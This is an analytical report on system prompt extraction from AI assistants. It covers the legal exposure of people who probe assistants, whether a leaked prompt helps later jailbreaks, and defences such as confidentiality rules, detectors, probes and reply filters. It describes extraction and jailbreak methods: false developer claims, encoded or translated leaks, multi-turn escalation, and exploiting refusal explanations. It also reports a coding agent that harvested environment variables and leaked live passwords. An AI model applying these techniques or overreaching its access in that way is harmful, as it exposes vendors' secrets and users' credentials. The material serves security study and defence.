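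AI companies' terms of use commonly prohibit users from reverse engineering a service or trying to discover its underlying components, and a vendor could argue that this covers extracting a system prompt. If a user breaks the terms, the vendor can close their account or sue for breach of contract, but the breach is not a crime in itself.

US courts have enforced contracts that prohibit reverse engineering. In *Bowers v. Baystate Technologies* (2003), a federal appeals court upheld such a ban in a software licence, although copyright law might have permitted the practice. The router maker could therefore use a contract to prohibit reverse engineering that the law would otherwise allow.

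EU law gives more protection to people who have a lawful copy of a program. Under the Software Directive of 2009, they may observe, study and test how the program works while they run it, and a contract can't remove that right. But the directive allows decompiling mainly where it is indispensable for making an independently written program work with the original. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a lawful purchaser may also decompile a program to correct errors.

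These rules would help the washing machine's owner, who wanted a separate program to work with the machine, more than an engineer who decompiled the router's software out of curiosity. They probably wouldn't help the customer who questions the website's assistant, because that customer has no copy of the program. The customer would have to rely on other rules, including those on trade secrets.

### Trade secrets

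A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A system prompt could qualify, but a vendor that includes it in a public software package or sends it to every visitor's browser would struggle to show that it took such steps. It is debatable whether instructing the model to keep the prompt private counts as a reasonable step, since models often disclose such text anyway.

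The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also considers how a secret was obtained, treating reverse engineering as lawful and misrepresentation as improper. A customer who plainly asks what the reset button does has not misrepresented anything. A questioner who poses as one of the vendor's developers, as happened with Bing Chat, has a weaker defense, and several of JustAsk's strategies rely on similar false claims. The questioner could reply that no person was deceived, since the false claim was made only to a model.

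The act also prohibits inducing someone to break a duty of secrecy. If the customer had talked a human support worker into reading out the staff note, the router maker could try to rely on this. The rule is harder to apply to the assistant, because a model has no legal duties to break.

The number of questions may matter as well. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a program had collected millions of insurance quotes from a website where anyone could get them one at a time. A US appeals court held that this could still be unlawful even though each quote was public, because taking enough of them might amount to taking the protected database behind them. Extracting a system prompt requires far fewer requests, but a vendor could use the same reasoning against someone who assembled a secret from individually harmless replies.

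In the EU, the Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 explicitly allows people to learn a secret by observing, studying, disassembling or testing a product that is publicly available or lawfully in their possession. This does not apply if they have a valid legal duty, such as one created by a contract, that limits how they may acquire the secret. Repeated questioning of a public assistant looks much like testing, so the customer's legal position could depend on whether the terms of use validly prohibit it.

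The directive has a separate exception for people who reveal misconduct or wrongdoing to protect the public interest. Someone in Redact's position could try to rely on it if a company claimed that hidden instructions were a trade secret. It would do little to help a customer who only wanted to see the router's connection logs.

### Unauthorised access

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law on computer access, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided that people exceed authorised access when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. Misusing information they are entitled to obtain does not count. The court did not decide whether only technical barriers can put something off limits or whether contracts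 and policies can too.

Elicitation is hard to fit into this test. The router maker lets anyone send messages to its assistant, and the staff note comes back in an ordinary reply. The company could argue that the note was off limits and that the customer tricked the assistant into fetching it. The customer could answer that there was no barrier, because the company had connected the assistant to the folder and the assistant sent the text. The customer's argument is stronger if a plain question was enough, and weaker if the customer used deception to get around repeated refusals.

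Since 2022, US Justice Department policy has directed prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. A company can still sue, so researchers may also want a safe harbour, a vendor's promise not to sue or ban those who follow stated rules.

OpenEvidence, a US company with an AI assistant for doctors, made several of these arguments in a Massachusetts federal court in February 2025. In *OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical*, it accused a Canadian competitor of using false credentials to get into the service and then trying to extract its system prompt through prompt injection. Its claims included misappropriation of trade secrets, unauthorised access and breach of contract.

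The alleged false credentials make this a stronger case for the vendor than one about an assistant open to everyone. They could support the claims of misrepresentation and unauthorised access, whatever a court thought of the prompts themselves. A competitor is also more likely than a curious customer to gain commercially from a system prompt. The complaint contains only OpenEvidence's allegations, so it shows how a vendor might argue but does not establish that prompt injection is illegal.

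### Technical locks

The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans breaking digital locks, with jailbreaking exemptions for phones and routers. The ban applies to technical measures that control access to a copyrighted work, such as encryption on the router's update file. It is much less clear that a model's refusal to reveal its system prompt counts. The prompt may be long and original enough for copyright to protect it, but a model's tendency to decline certain requests is an unreliable way to control access. A guardrail that blocks any reply containing the prompt looks more like an access control, so getting past it could carry more legal risk.

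Researchers asked for an exemption from the ban on circumventing protections on generative AI systems so they could study bias and similar problems. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, rejected the request in October 2024 on the Copyright Office's recommendation. The Office found that the difficulties the researchers described came mainly from AI companies' control over their own platforms. For example, a company can suspend a researcher's account under its terms of use, and an exemption would not prevent that.

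The decision did not give researchers the explicit protection they wanted, but it did not make questioning an assistant illegal. Researchers need no exemption for methods that don't bypass an access control, because the ban doesn't cover them, but it is unclear which methods those are.

People who examine devices have more legal exemptions to rely on. Besides jailbreaking, the exemptions from October 2024, which run until October 2027, cover good-faith security research and the repair of consumer devices, each with its own conditions. An engineer who decrypts the router's update file to look for security flaws has a better claim to an exemption than one who only wants to find hidden menus. If US law applied and there was a lock to bypass, the washing machine's owner could argue that restoring a function the machine had when new is a repair.

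An exemption lifts only the ban on circumvention. An engineer who qualifies for one can still breach a contract or infringe copyright, for instance by publishing the decompiled code in full.

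## What a leaked setting adds to a jailbreak

Extracting a rule from a model doesn't make the model break it. If the router customer obtains the whole system prompt and finds a line forbidding help with bypassing parental controls, the assistant will still refuse such requests. The customer now knows why it refuses, which may help them get past the refusal.

A disclosure succeeds if the extracted text matches the actual hidden text, while a jailbreak succeeds if the model does something forbidden. An attacker can cause that without seeing the model's instructions. A successful disclosure is also a jailbreak when the prompt contains a confidentiality rule, as Bing Chat's did, but even then the only forbidden thing the model has done is release the text.

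Many such disclosures don't affect safety. For example, the generic descriptions that JustAsk obtained from most of its 41 models give an attacker almost no useful information.

### Which details are worth having

Suppose the router maker has expanded its assistant, which can now look up a customer's router and restart it remotely. Four kinds of detail could leak from its hidden text, here in rough order of their use to an attacker:

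| Leaked detail | Example | What an attacker gains | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone and persona | Be cheerful and keep answers short | Very little, beyond help in imitating the assistant | Nothing needed |
| Refusal rules and exceptions | Explain parental controls only to the account holder | A condition that a request should appear to meet | Software that checks who the user is |
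| Tool names and permissions | A tool that restarts any router, given its serial number | A specific action to aim for | Permission checks in the tool itself |
| Credentials | The password to the customer database | Direct access, with no jailbreak needed | Changing the password |

*LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* gives examples of the last three. It is an entry in a list of security risks from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). In one, a bank's chatbot reveals that customers can move at most $5,000 a day, and OWASP warns that attackers could use this to exceed the limit. But knowing the limit would only help them if the bank relied on the chatbot, rather than its payment system, to enforce it.

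The order in the table is therefore only a default. A leaked refusal rule could be more dangerous than a leaked tool name if the rule is the only thing keeping strangers out of someone's account. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a guide for software developers, also rates severity by what the hidden text contains and how far the application relies on its secrecy. The ratings run from informational, for text with no secrets or security rules, to critical, for text with working credentials or for an application that relies on secrecy to decide who may do what.

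### The argument from reconnaissance

A leak that does no harm by itself could still help an attacker prepare for a later attack, which security specialists call reconnaissance. An attacker who has read a refusal rule knows which requests the model will decline and which exceptions it will allow, and can write a request to fit an exception. Tool descriptions show what the assistant can do and what inputs each tool expects. In one of SecureFlag's scenarios, an attacker obtains only tool names and parameters, with no password and no broken rule, but these provide specific targets for prompt injection.

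According to OWASP's 2025 entry, people who use an application can work out many of its restrictions by sending messages and seeing how it responds. If so, the leak mainly saves the attacker time.

Needing fewer attempts could still matter. Suppose an attacker can think of 20 excuses for wanting to change someone's parental controls, and the assistant accepts exactly one of them. Trying them in random order takes 10.5 attempts on average, while an attacker who has read the leaked rule needs only one. If the router maker suspends accounts after five refusals, an attacker without the rule has only a 25% chance of finding the right excuse in time. The leak helps much less if the attacker can open another account.

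The attacker also need not be the person who extracted the prompt. Li and colleagues tested their extraction method, ExtraHerO, partly on prompts from public collections of leaked ones. An attacker who starts from such a collection asks the assistant no suspicious questions about its instructions, so the vendor has no extraction attempt to notice.

### How much extracted prompts helped

Li and colleagues tested the argument directly. They measured adversarial utility, which is the success rate of a later attack that uses the extracted prompt minus the success rate without it. For example, if an attack works 20% of the time without the prompt and 50% with it, the adversarial utility is 30 percentage points.

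Researchers gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, 150 system prompts and tried to recover them with six extraction methods. Three of the methods (output2prompt, PRSA and T-GPS) infer the system prompt from the model's ordinary replies. The researchers then used prompt injection to try to make the model abandon its job and print a fixed, harmless phrase.

| Extraction method | Important terms recovered | Later attack succeeded | Gain in points |
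|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13% | – |
| output2prompt | 0.3% | 41% | 27 |
| PRSA | 5% | 53% | 39 |
| Direct requests | 17% | 54% | 41 |
| Continuing a typical opening line | 20% | 67% | 53 |
| T-GPS | 10% | 71% | 57 |
| ExtraHerO | 31% | 77% | 63 |

The paper's summary gives a much smaller figure for adversarial utility on chatbots, 6.0%, but this is ExtraHerO's lead over T-GPS, the next best method, not an attacker's gain from having a prompt. With 150 prompts per method, a six-point lead could easily be chance. The main text also puts the worst method's gain at 6.67%, although the paper's table gives 27 points.

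The reported gains are very large, but the first row of results casts doubt on their cause. The attack succeeded three times as often with the text from output2prompt as without it, even though that text contained almost none of the important terms. Knowledge of the hidden rules is therefore unlikely to explain this increase.

The wording of the attack may explain part of this. When Li and colleagues attacked without an extracted prompt, they bluntly demanded that the model disregard earlier instructions, which developers commonly train models to resist. When they included an extracted prompt, they used less confrontational wording. The experiment has no condition that separates the effect of the leaked text from the effect of the better request. Adding any long passage about the assistant's job might also have distracted the model from its instructions.

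Using output2prompt as the baseline gives a rough correction, since its attacks had the new wording and plenty of text but little real content. This reduces ExtraHerO's gain from 63 points to 36, which is still substantial. Methods that recovered more of the prompt also tended to help more, which is consistent with the reconnaissance argument. T-GPS was an exception, as it recovered fewer important terms than direct requests but helped more.

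A better control would have been an unrelated product's system prompt, cut to the same length and inserted with the same wording. If it had worked as well as the real prompt, the secret content would have contributed nothing.

The result is also limited evidence about jailbreaks because the attack's goal is to make the model print a harmless phrase. Printing it disobeys the developer, but safety training doesn't teach models to refuse it. A model that prints the phrase might still refuse to explain how to make a weapon, whether or not the request includes the extracted prompt.

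Li and colleagues also tested six agents that operate phones, websites or desktop computers through their screens. They attacked the agents with a web page containing visible text meant to stop them from finishing their tasks. The page gave a general command unless the researchers had an extracted prompt, in which case it named a specific action they had picked from it. The wording changed here too, but the change depended on the leaked content.

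The earlier extraction methods recovered none of the important terms from most of these agents. ExtraHerO recovered 4% to 77% of them, depending on the agent. It obtained the names and inputs of the functions that AppAgent, which operates smartphones, uses for tapping, typing, long presses and swiping. The paper puts ExtraHerO's average advantage in the later attack at 30.5%. ExtraHerO did less well on an agent called Browser Use, but the researchers were able to use a leaked tool name to send that agent to a page of their choice.

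These results are evidence that tool names help an attacker, and this evidence is stronger than the chatbot evidence that leaked rules help. They fit the ranking above, in which a tool name is more useful than a description of the assistant's manner. But they concern attackers who disrupt an agent's work and do not show that a leaked prompt makes a model more willing to produce dangerous content.

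### Whether secrecy should count as security

OWASP said in 2025 that "the system prompt should not be considered a secret" or used as a security control. If a leaked prompt contains a database password, the mistake was putting the password there. If it reveals that administrators can change customer records, the danger is that the model decides who counts as an administrator. Keeping the prompt hidden would not fix either flaw.

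The same entry includes a scenario that seems to conflict with this, because the leak contributes to the attack. An attacker extracts a prompt that prohibits offensive content, external links and running code, then uses prompt injection to get past those instructions, which helps the attacker run code on the system. OWASP could reply that the application should never have relied on an instruction to stop the model from running code, and that the attacker might have succeeded without seeing the prompt.

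The two claims are compatible, because a vendor can design its product as if everyone had read the prompt and still prefer that attackers haven't. The 2026 edition of the list leans further towards this view. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's summary, explains that the entry is now called Hidden Context Exposure and also covers tool descriptions, retrieved documents and other unseen text. It treats exposure as amplifying other risks, since leaked rules help an attacker aim an injection and leaked tool descriptions show what the assistant could be made to do. It also advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover all of this text.

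The entry moved from seventh place in 2025 to eighth in 2026, but the ranking is a poor measure of how much harm leaks cause because, according to Invicti, three-quarters of it comes from a vote among practitioners. The rest comes from a collection of 7,714 reported incidents. Prompt injection came first overall, although it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes this difference to defences that stop many attacks before they become incidents, which is plausible but hard to check from incident reports.

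Anthropic and xAI have published system prompts for their assistants. If reading a system prompt helps attackers much, publishing it should make the model easier to jailbreak. Neither OWASP's 2025 entry nor the experiments by Li and colleagues measure that effect. The experiments come closest, but they used extracted copies of prompts, which were often poor, and a harmless target phrase.

Researchers could test how much a leaked prompt helps attackers by keeping one model and one system prompt fixed and randomly giving attackers the real prompt, another product's prompt or no prompt. Any difference between the first two groups would show the value of the prompt's content. A small difference would support OWASP's view, though only for the kinds of detail that the prompt contained. This would be a better test than comparing vendors that publish their prompts with vendors that don't, because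 their models also differ in safety training. A comparison before and after publication has a similar problem if the vendor updates the model or its guardrails at around the same time.

### Success depends on the turn budget

Such a test would also have to define a successful jailbreak. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a review by a different research group, offers useful definitions. Its title stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of review common in security research. The review counts an attack as multi-turn if it involves at least two messages and their replies, or if the attacker coordinates several conversations. A single message containing an invented dialogue doesn't qualify.

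The attacker has a maximum number of turns, called the turn budget. A judge, often another model, scores the output, and the attack succeeds if any score reaches a set threshold within that budget. In the review's own experiments, GPT-4o scored replies from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the threshold was 4.

A success rate means little unless the reader knows how many steps the attacker was allowed. In one experiment on Llama 3, a 2024 model from Meta, the attack began with mild questions and became more direct in even steps. It had succeeded on 2% of targets by the second step and 68% by the fourth. A vendor that tested only the first two steps would have concluded that the model was nearly immune.

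What the attacker does with the turns matters even more. The same review compared a single direct request with up to ten reworded retries and with a conversation that built up gradually from harmless, related topics. The targets were 100 harmful behaviours from a public test set, and all four models date from 2024:

| Model | Direct request | Reworded retries | Gradual escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
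| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Retries raised the success rate by only two to six percentage points. If each of ten tries on GPT-4o had an independent 12% chance of success, they would have succeeded on about 72% of the targets. The actual figure was 18%, which suggests that the model answers some requests readily and refuses others almost no matter how often someone rewords them. Escalation, also limited to ten turns, got past many of those refusals.

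A second experiment used seven older open models and varied the order of the questions while holding the number of turns constant. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues write that a steadily rising order worked best on all seven, though in their results it was the outright best on four and tied for best on the other three. Together, the two experiments are reasonable evidence that how a conversation is organised matters, not just its length, at least for these models.

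This matters for leaked prompts because a leak might help an attacker plan a conversation. Someone who knows the exceptions to a refusal rule could build up to one of them over several turns. The chatbot attack in the ExtraHerO experiments used a single injected instruction, so it couldn't show this benefit. Any test that allows only one message could likewise underestimate how much a leaked prompt helps. The review's formal model includes the system prompt in the conversation's starting context, but the review's experiments don't vary whether the attacker has read it.

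### What a probing experiment should record

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues criticise earlier research for reporting mainly success rates, which don't show why an attack worked. Better-organised attacks also tend to produce longer conversations, so an apparent difference between two methods may be due to conversation length. Studies should report every success rate with the number of attempts, the number of turns per attempt and the threshold. They should also report how many candidate replies the attacker could choose from, because an attacker who generates five replies and counts the best one has had five chances.

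The record should also include the attacker's resources. Another of the review's experiments compared versions of a seven-turn attack. Against GPT-4o, a version that followed one fixed plan succeeded on 54% of targets, while a version in which a language model read the whole conversation and chose the next move succeeded on 82%. On the newer Gemini 3.1 Flash, the figures were 27% and 47%. A vendor that tests only with a fixed script may therefore underestimate how often an adaptive attack would succeed.

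Most existing methods also stay within one conversation. The review classifies 34 of the 45 multi-turn methods it covers this way, while the other 11 use several branches or sessions. This affects what a defender can notice, because an attack that looks harmless at one of the review's three levels of monitoring (one turn, one session or several linked sessions) may be obvious at the next. An attacker could easily extract a prompt in one session and use it for a jailbreak in another, perhaps weeks later and under a different account. An experiment should therefore state how much of this history the defence had access to.

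Recording which layer refused can change the interpretation of a result. Suppose researchers test 100 forbidden requests on the router assistant, first without the leaked system prompt and then with it:

| Outcome | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail blocked the request | 50 | 50 |
| Model refused | 40 | 20 |
| Attack succeeded | 10 | 30 |

With the leaked setting, the overall success rate rises from 10% to 30%. Among the 50 requests that reached the model, it rises from 20% to 60%. The leak has made the model much easier to jailbreak, but the guardrail blocks as many requests as before. A vendor that saw only the totals wouldn't know which of the two needed work. Outsiders may have to use a refusal's wording and timing to infer which layer produced it, and should say how sure they are.

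Researchers should also report failed attempts, because publishing only the best result exaggerates how much a leaked prompt helps. Suppose an attack works 20% of the time with or without the prompt. If researchers try five ways of using the prompt, with 100 requests each, they can expect the best of the five to succeed about 25% of the time by chance, which would make the prompt look mildly helpful.

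Failed attempts matter even more for the claim that a leak saves the attacker effort. Suppose an attack succeeds after three tries against one target and fails against nine others after 20 tries each. Averaging only the successes gives three tries, but the attacker made 183 to succeed once. Quarkslab's account of its support assistant is useful partly because El Yadini reports the 129 attempts that failed before the team changed its approach. Had the account started with the first leak, the assistant would have looked far easier to question than it was.

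## What stops a setting from leaking

The router maker needed only a minute to add the line telling its assistant to keep staff notes private. Such a rule is the weakest defence a vendor can choose, because the model must withhold a secret whose full text is in its context. Other defences check the questions, the model's internal state or the replies. The most reliable defences never give the model the secret.

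### Telling the model to keep quiet

Zheng and colleagues tested confidentiality rules in January 2026 by placing known prompts in four models. They compared prompts with no rule, with a plain instruction not to reveal the prompt, and with a detailed rule that described extraction tactics and how to respond to them. The scores show how similar the extracted text was to the real prompt:

| Model | No rule | Plain rule | Detailed rule |
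|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

The plain rule cut the average similarity by 6.0% and the detailed rule by 18.4%. Most of the plain rule's effect came from Grok, and the reduction on the other three models was only 3%. Claude Opus 4.5 leaked slightly more with the plain rule than without it, though the difference is small enough to be chance.

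These percentages may make the rules look weaker than they are, since a model's usual description of itself already accounts for part of the score. If that description alone would score 0.50, the detailed rule removed about 60% of the similarity that came from the hidden text, and the plain rule removed about 20%. Nobody measured what the description alone would score. But the detailed rule described the tactics in the researchers' own catalogue, so it might do worse against other tactics.

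Better wording can help too. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Automated Framework to Evaluate and Harden LLM System Instructions against Encoding Attacks*, started with 46 system prompts that four models had kept private when asked directly. They then requested the same text in other formats, and the models often complied. Next, they had a reasoning model rewrite each prompt. The new versions prohibited partial as well as full disclosure, told the model to refuse requests that would reveal the secret indirectly, and gave confidentiality priority over every other instruction. The table shows the share of prompts that leaked before and after the rewriting:

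| Model | Structured formats, before | Structured formats, after | Altered characters, before | Altered characters, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 98% | 67% | 41% | 7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 96% | 43% | 65% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% | 11% | 30% | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96% | 76% | 78% | 78% |

Structured formats are notations such as configuration files, and altered characters include simple ciphers and odd spellings. The paper describes these figures as averages over the formats in each group, but many are higher than the rate for any single format it lists. They are more likely the share of prompts that leaked in at least one format.

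Rewriting the prompts helped three of the models considerably and Llama 3 8B much less. Leaks became slightly more common for three formats on Llama and one on GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 mini judged which replies were leaks before the rewriting, but GPT-OSS-120B judged them afterwards, so some of the improvement isn't real if the second judge was more lenient. All four target models date from 2025 or earlier.

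Secrecy rules also affect customers who have no interest in secrets. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) studied this with Gandalf, an online game from the security company Lakera in which players try to get a password out of an assistant. They sent ordinary questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, with and without instructions to protect the password. A long, strict instruction made the replies noticeably shorter and changed their content, even when the model didn't refuse. A short instruction had a smaller effect. Shorter replies aren't always worse, but a router maker that counted only refusals would miss these changes.

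### Checking the questions

A vendor can also use a detector to screen questions before they reach the model. The simplest kind scores each question separately and blocks those that look like extraction attempts. It misses attempts spread over several harmless-looking messages, so Nayan and colleagues built AdvGuard (October 2026), which also checks how the questions in a session relate to each other.

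AdvGuard first uses a small language model to give each question a risk score from 0 to 1, and blocks the question if the score is above 0.8. If the question passes, AdvGuard compares its meaning with that of earlier questions and links it to the closest one if the two are similar enough. Someone who keeps rewording the same request builds up a large cluster of strongly linked questions. Once a cluster has 30 questions and its links add up to an unusually high total, a second program examines the pattern of links. If it classifies the pattern as extraction, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

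In tests that mixed attacks into streams of harmless questions, AdvGuard caught 91% to 100% of the attack questions and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the harmless ones. When the harmless questions came from real multi-turn conversations, it caught every attack question and wrongly flagged 1.3% to 3.4% of the harmless ones. The risk score alone caught only 69% of the attack questions in those conversations. Looking at the whole session clearly helps, and it adds about 33 milliseconds per question.

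Even a false-alarm rate of 3.4% could cause trouble on a real website. The mixed streams had one attack question for every nine harmless ones, but a router maker might see one attack question in a thousand. Out of 100,000 questions, AdvGuard would catch at most 100 attack questions and flag about 3,400 harmless ones, so around 97% of its alarms would be wrong. A customer who rephrases a question because the connection still drops looks rather like someone probing for a secret, and a false alarm could end that customer's session.

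The session check also needs more questions than many leaks take. Of the 41 models that JustAsk questioned, 33 described their instructions after one direct request, long before a cluster could reach 30 questions. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that short sessions, several accounts and heavy rewording could help an attacker avoid detection. AdvGuard may also miss a leak of the router's staff note, because it looks for attempts to extract a system prompt, and a customer's ordinary question about what the reset button does could make the search tool fetch the note.

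### Reading the model's internal state

A vendor can examine how the model processes a question instead of judging the question itself. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I've Decided to Leak*, did this with a probe, a simple statistical formula that estimates the chance of a leak from the numbers inside a model. The probe uses the model's internal state at the end of the user's message, before the model has produced any of its reply.

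The researchers combined 212 system prompts with 44 extraction requests and collected 17 replies to each combination. They labelled a combination as leaking if any reply revealed the main content of the prompt, even in translation or code. They then trained probes on three open models from 2024: Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen 2.5. Each probe scored a leaking combination higher than a non-leaking one more than 90% of the time, even when both the prompt and the type of request were absent from its training data.

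Collecting many replies revealed more leaks. GPT-4o, which the researchers tested for leaks but couldn't probe, leaked in 37% of the combinations, and about half of those leaks appeared only when the replies included some randomness. A vendor that tests a defence with one fixed reply per question could therefore miss about half of the requests that work.

The researchers also compared a probe on the smaller Qwen model with methods that check the finished reply. They used requests designed to disguise the leaked text by translating or encoding it:

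| Method | Leaking requests caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the reply's wording with the prompt, strict threshold | 45% | 0% |
| Comparing the reply's wording with the prompt, loose threshold | 66% | 1% |
| Asking another language model to judge the reply | 99.5% | 9% |
| Probe | 89% | 2% |

The false-alarm rates are derived from the paper's precision figures and cover both 3,392 ordinary questions and 458 failed extraction requests. The probe raised about 90 false alarms. Ordinary customers would hardly notice if most of these were for failed extraction requests, but if all of them were for ordinary questions, 2.7% of those questions would be flagged.

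The probe is fast and takes little compute, but it needs access to the model's internal state. OpenAI could run one on its own models, but a router maker that rents a model through an API normally can't.

### Checking the replies

The router maker can check replies without access to the model's internals. It can't predict every question that might draw out the staff note, but it has the note's exact text, so a filter can compare each reply with the note and block close matches. The demand for raw data that finally worked for Quarkslab would have passed many filters that check questions, but the internal documents in the replies would have been easier to recognise.

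The weakness is that the same secret can take many forms. A filter that looks for the English text of the note will miss a French translation, and one that looks for "13 seconds" will miss a reply that gives the number one digit at a time. Nayan and colleagues compared several defences against two automated attacks, PLeak and LeakAgent. These are the averages over both attacks and four open models released between 2019 and 2024:

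| Defence | Whole prompt recovered | Similarity to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 0.94 |
| Reminders before and after the user's question | 69% | 0.83 |
| Removing prompt text from replies | 18% | 0.49 |
| Replacing the prompt with a version that is hard to extract | 3% | 0.18 |
| AdvGuard | 2% | 0.14 |
| PromptKeeper | 1% | 0.12 |

Removing the prompt's text from replies usually stopped the attacker from getting a complete copy, but a similarity of 0.49 suggests that much of it still leaked in fragments or paraphrase. PromptKeeper, which did best, tests statistically whether the hidden prompt shaped a reply. If it finds signs of this, it discards the reply and has the model write another using a dummy prompt, so the customer still gets an answer and the secret can't be in it. AdvGuard did nearly as well without seeing the prompt or the replies, which makes it easier to add to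 an existing product.

The models in this test were small or old, and one was GPT-2 from 2019, so the ranking is more useful than the exact figures. A reply filter may make the customer wait longer for the first words, because the software has to check text before showing it. A filter that protects the staff note could also block correct answers from the public manual, since both explain how to hold down the reset button.

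### Uniform refusals and limits on questions

Blocking a reply can reveal information, and so can explaining a refusal. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reported that Microsoft's Copilot assistant gave a reason each time it declined a request, and that researchers at the security company Varonis used each reason to choose their next question. They eventually learned of an undocumented setting in the web addresses that open Copilot. According to Varonis' *CoSnitch*, an attacker could use the setting to write a link that ran the attacker's instructions as soon as a victim opened it.

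A uniform refusal would have made the hidden setting harder to uncover. The router assistant could reply that it covers only the features in the published manual, and direct the customer to human support. It would have to give the same reply, after the same delay, when asked about modes that don't exist. Customers with legitimate questions would get no explanation, though the referral to human support would partly make up for that.

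Uniform refusals don't fix the underlying flaw. Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers without publishing how, and TechRadar speculates that the company told Copilot to stop explaining its guardrails. That change alone wouldn't be enough, because the setting would still work for anyone who already knew about it or found it in the website's code.

Rate limits restrict how many questions one person can ask in a given time. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a limit of 20 questions a day reduces the chance of a leak that day to 18%. But a patient questioner can make 130 attempts within a week, or sooner with several accounts. Rate limits offer even less protection for the many models that discuss their instructions when first asked.

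A limit on suspicious questions works better than a limit on all questions. Pfister and colleagues examined the full sessions of players whose successful attacks had got past their individual checks. Ending a session after three flagged messages would have stopped 75% of these attacks, because the players had usually been flagged several times before succeeding. This figure is calculated from past games, and players who knew about the limit might have started new sessions or been more careful.

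Waiting for three flags before ending a session also protects ordinary customers. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 2% of harmless questions and each customer asks ten. Ending the session at the first flag would affect 18% of customers, while ending it at the third would affect fewer than one in a thousand. The third-flag figure would be higher if the same customers kept setting off the filter, for instance by asking about an awkward subject.

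### Weighing security against usefulness

A vendor could stop every leak by blocking every message, so a defence needs two scores. Pfister and colleagues measure security by the attacker failure rate, the share of attackers who never succeed in a session. They measure usefulness by the session completion rate, the share of ordinary users who finish a session without a block. The overall value of a defence is

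V = (1 − λ) × attacker failure rate + λ × session completion rate

where λ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much weight the vendor gives to usefulness.

Suppose the router maker can choose between a mild filter, which stops 80% of attackers and lets 99% of customers finish, and a strict one, which stops 95% of attackers and lets 90% of customers finish. With equal weights, the strict filter scores higher, 0.925 to 0.895. The mild filter scores higher if λ, the weight on customers finishing, is above 0.625. But if 10,000 people use the assistant and only ten are attackers, the strict filter stops one or two more attackers and interrupts about 900 more customers. Protecting a diagnostic mode doesn't justify that many interruptions, so λ should be high.

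The data on attackers came from a randomised version of Gandalf run in October and November 2024. It randomly assigned 15,448 players to different defences on the three OpenAI models and collected 279,675 prompts. Players needed the password to win a level, so the researchers didn't need a judge to decide what counted as a leak. To represent ordinary users, they used 1,000 general prompts and 60 harmless prompts they wrote to resemble attacks. For most defences, the completion rate differed greatly between these two sets. A router maker should therefore measure the completion rate on its own customers' questions, since people who ask about resets and passwords may set off more false alarms than people who ask for recipes.

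The game also tested a combined defence, which used a strict prompt, a check for certain words and a second language model that looked for malicious behaviour. Only 14.5% of attacks set off all three, so each caught attacks that another missed. Between 2.9% and 6.4% of the players who reached this defence beat it, depending on the assistant's job. Blocking a message when any one check flags it is the safest policy, but it also adds together the false alarms from all three. The best rule varied with λ and was often between requiring one flag and requiring all three.

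Giving the assistant a narrower job also seemed to help. Players solved an average of 1.50 levels against a general GPT-4o mini chatbot, compared with 1.12 when it could discuss only certain topics. The pattern was the same for the other two models. But players who reached the combined defence beat it more often on the narrow chatbot (6.4%) than on the general one (2.9%), perhaps because the harder early levels had left only the more skilled players.

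These results come from 2024 models protecting a single password, and players knew there was one to find. Pfister and colleagues also warn against ranking the individual defences by these results, because they put more work into some than others.

### Keeping the secret out of reach

All of these defences leave some risk of a leak because the model can still see the secret. Removing the secret eliminates that risk without causing more refusals or false alarms for customers. Removal is also easier to check, since a vendor can search a prompt for passwords but can't try every possible question.

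Credentials should be the first thing removed from the prompt. The router maker's server can log in to the customer database itself and give the model only the result, so the password never enters the context. Keeping passwords out of the prompt isn't enough if a tool can fetch them. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it collected the variables stored on the computer instead and leaked live passwords. A tool should therefore have access only to the files and values it needs.

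Permissions also need to be enforced in the server's code. AppSec Labs, a security consultancy, examined a large customer support chatbot that could write its own requests to the company's server. The server carried them out without checking whether the user was entitled to the data, and would have accepted a request to export all users' details. A rule in the prompt might have made the model less likely to send such a request, but a check in the server's code would have rejected it however the user had persuaded the model.

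For the router assistant, this means the restart tool should take the customer's identity from the login, not from the conversation. The server can then check whether that customer owns the router, so a false claim of ownership won't work even if the model accepts it.

The staff note leaked because the company had indexed the whole support folder. The search software should exclude staff documents before it runs a customer's search, so that they never reach the model. It could still include them for support workers who have logged in. If access depended on the model instead, a customer might get the documents by claiming to be staff. Excluding them requires somebody to label each document and keep the labels up to date. Customers might also lose useful advice from the staff notes, unless the company writes public versions.

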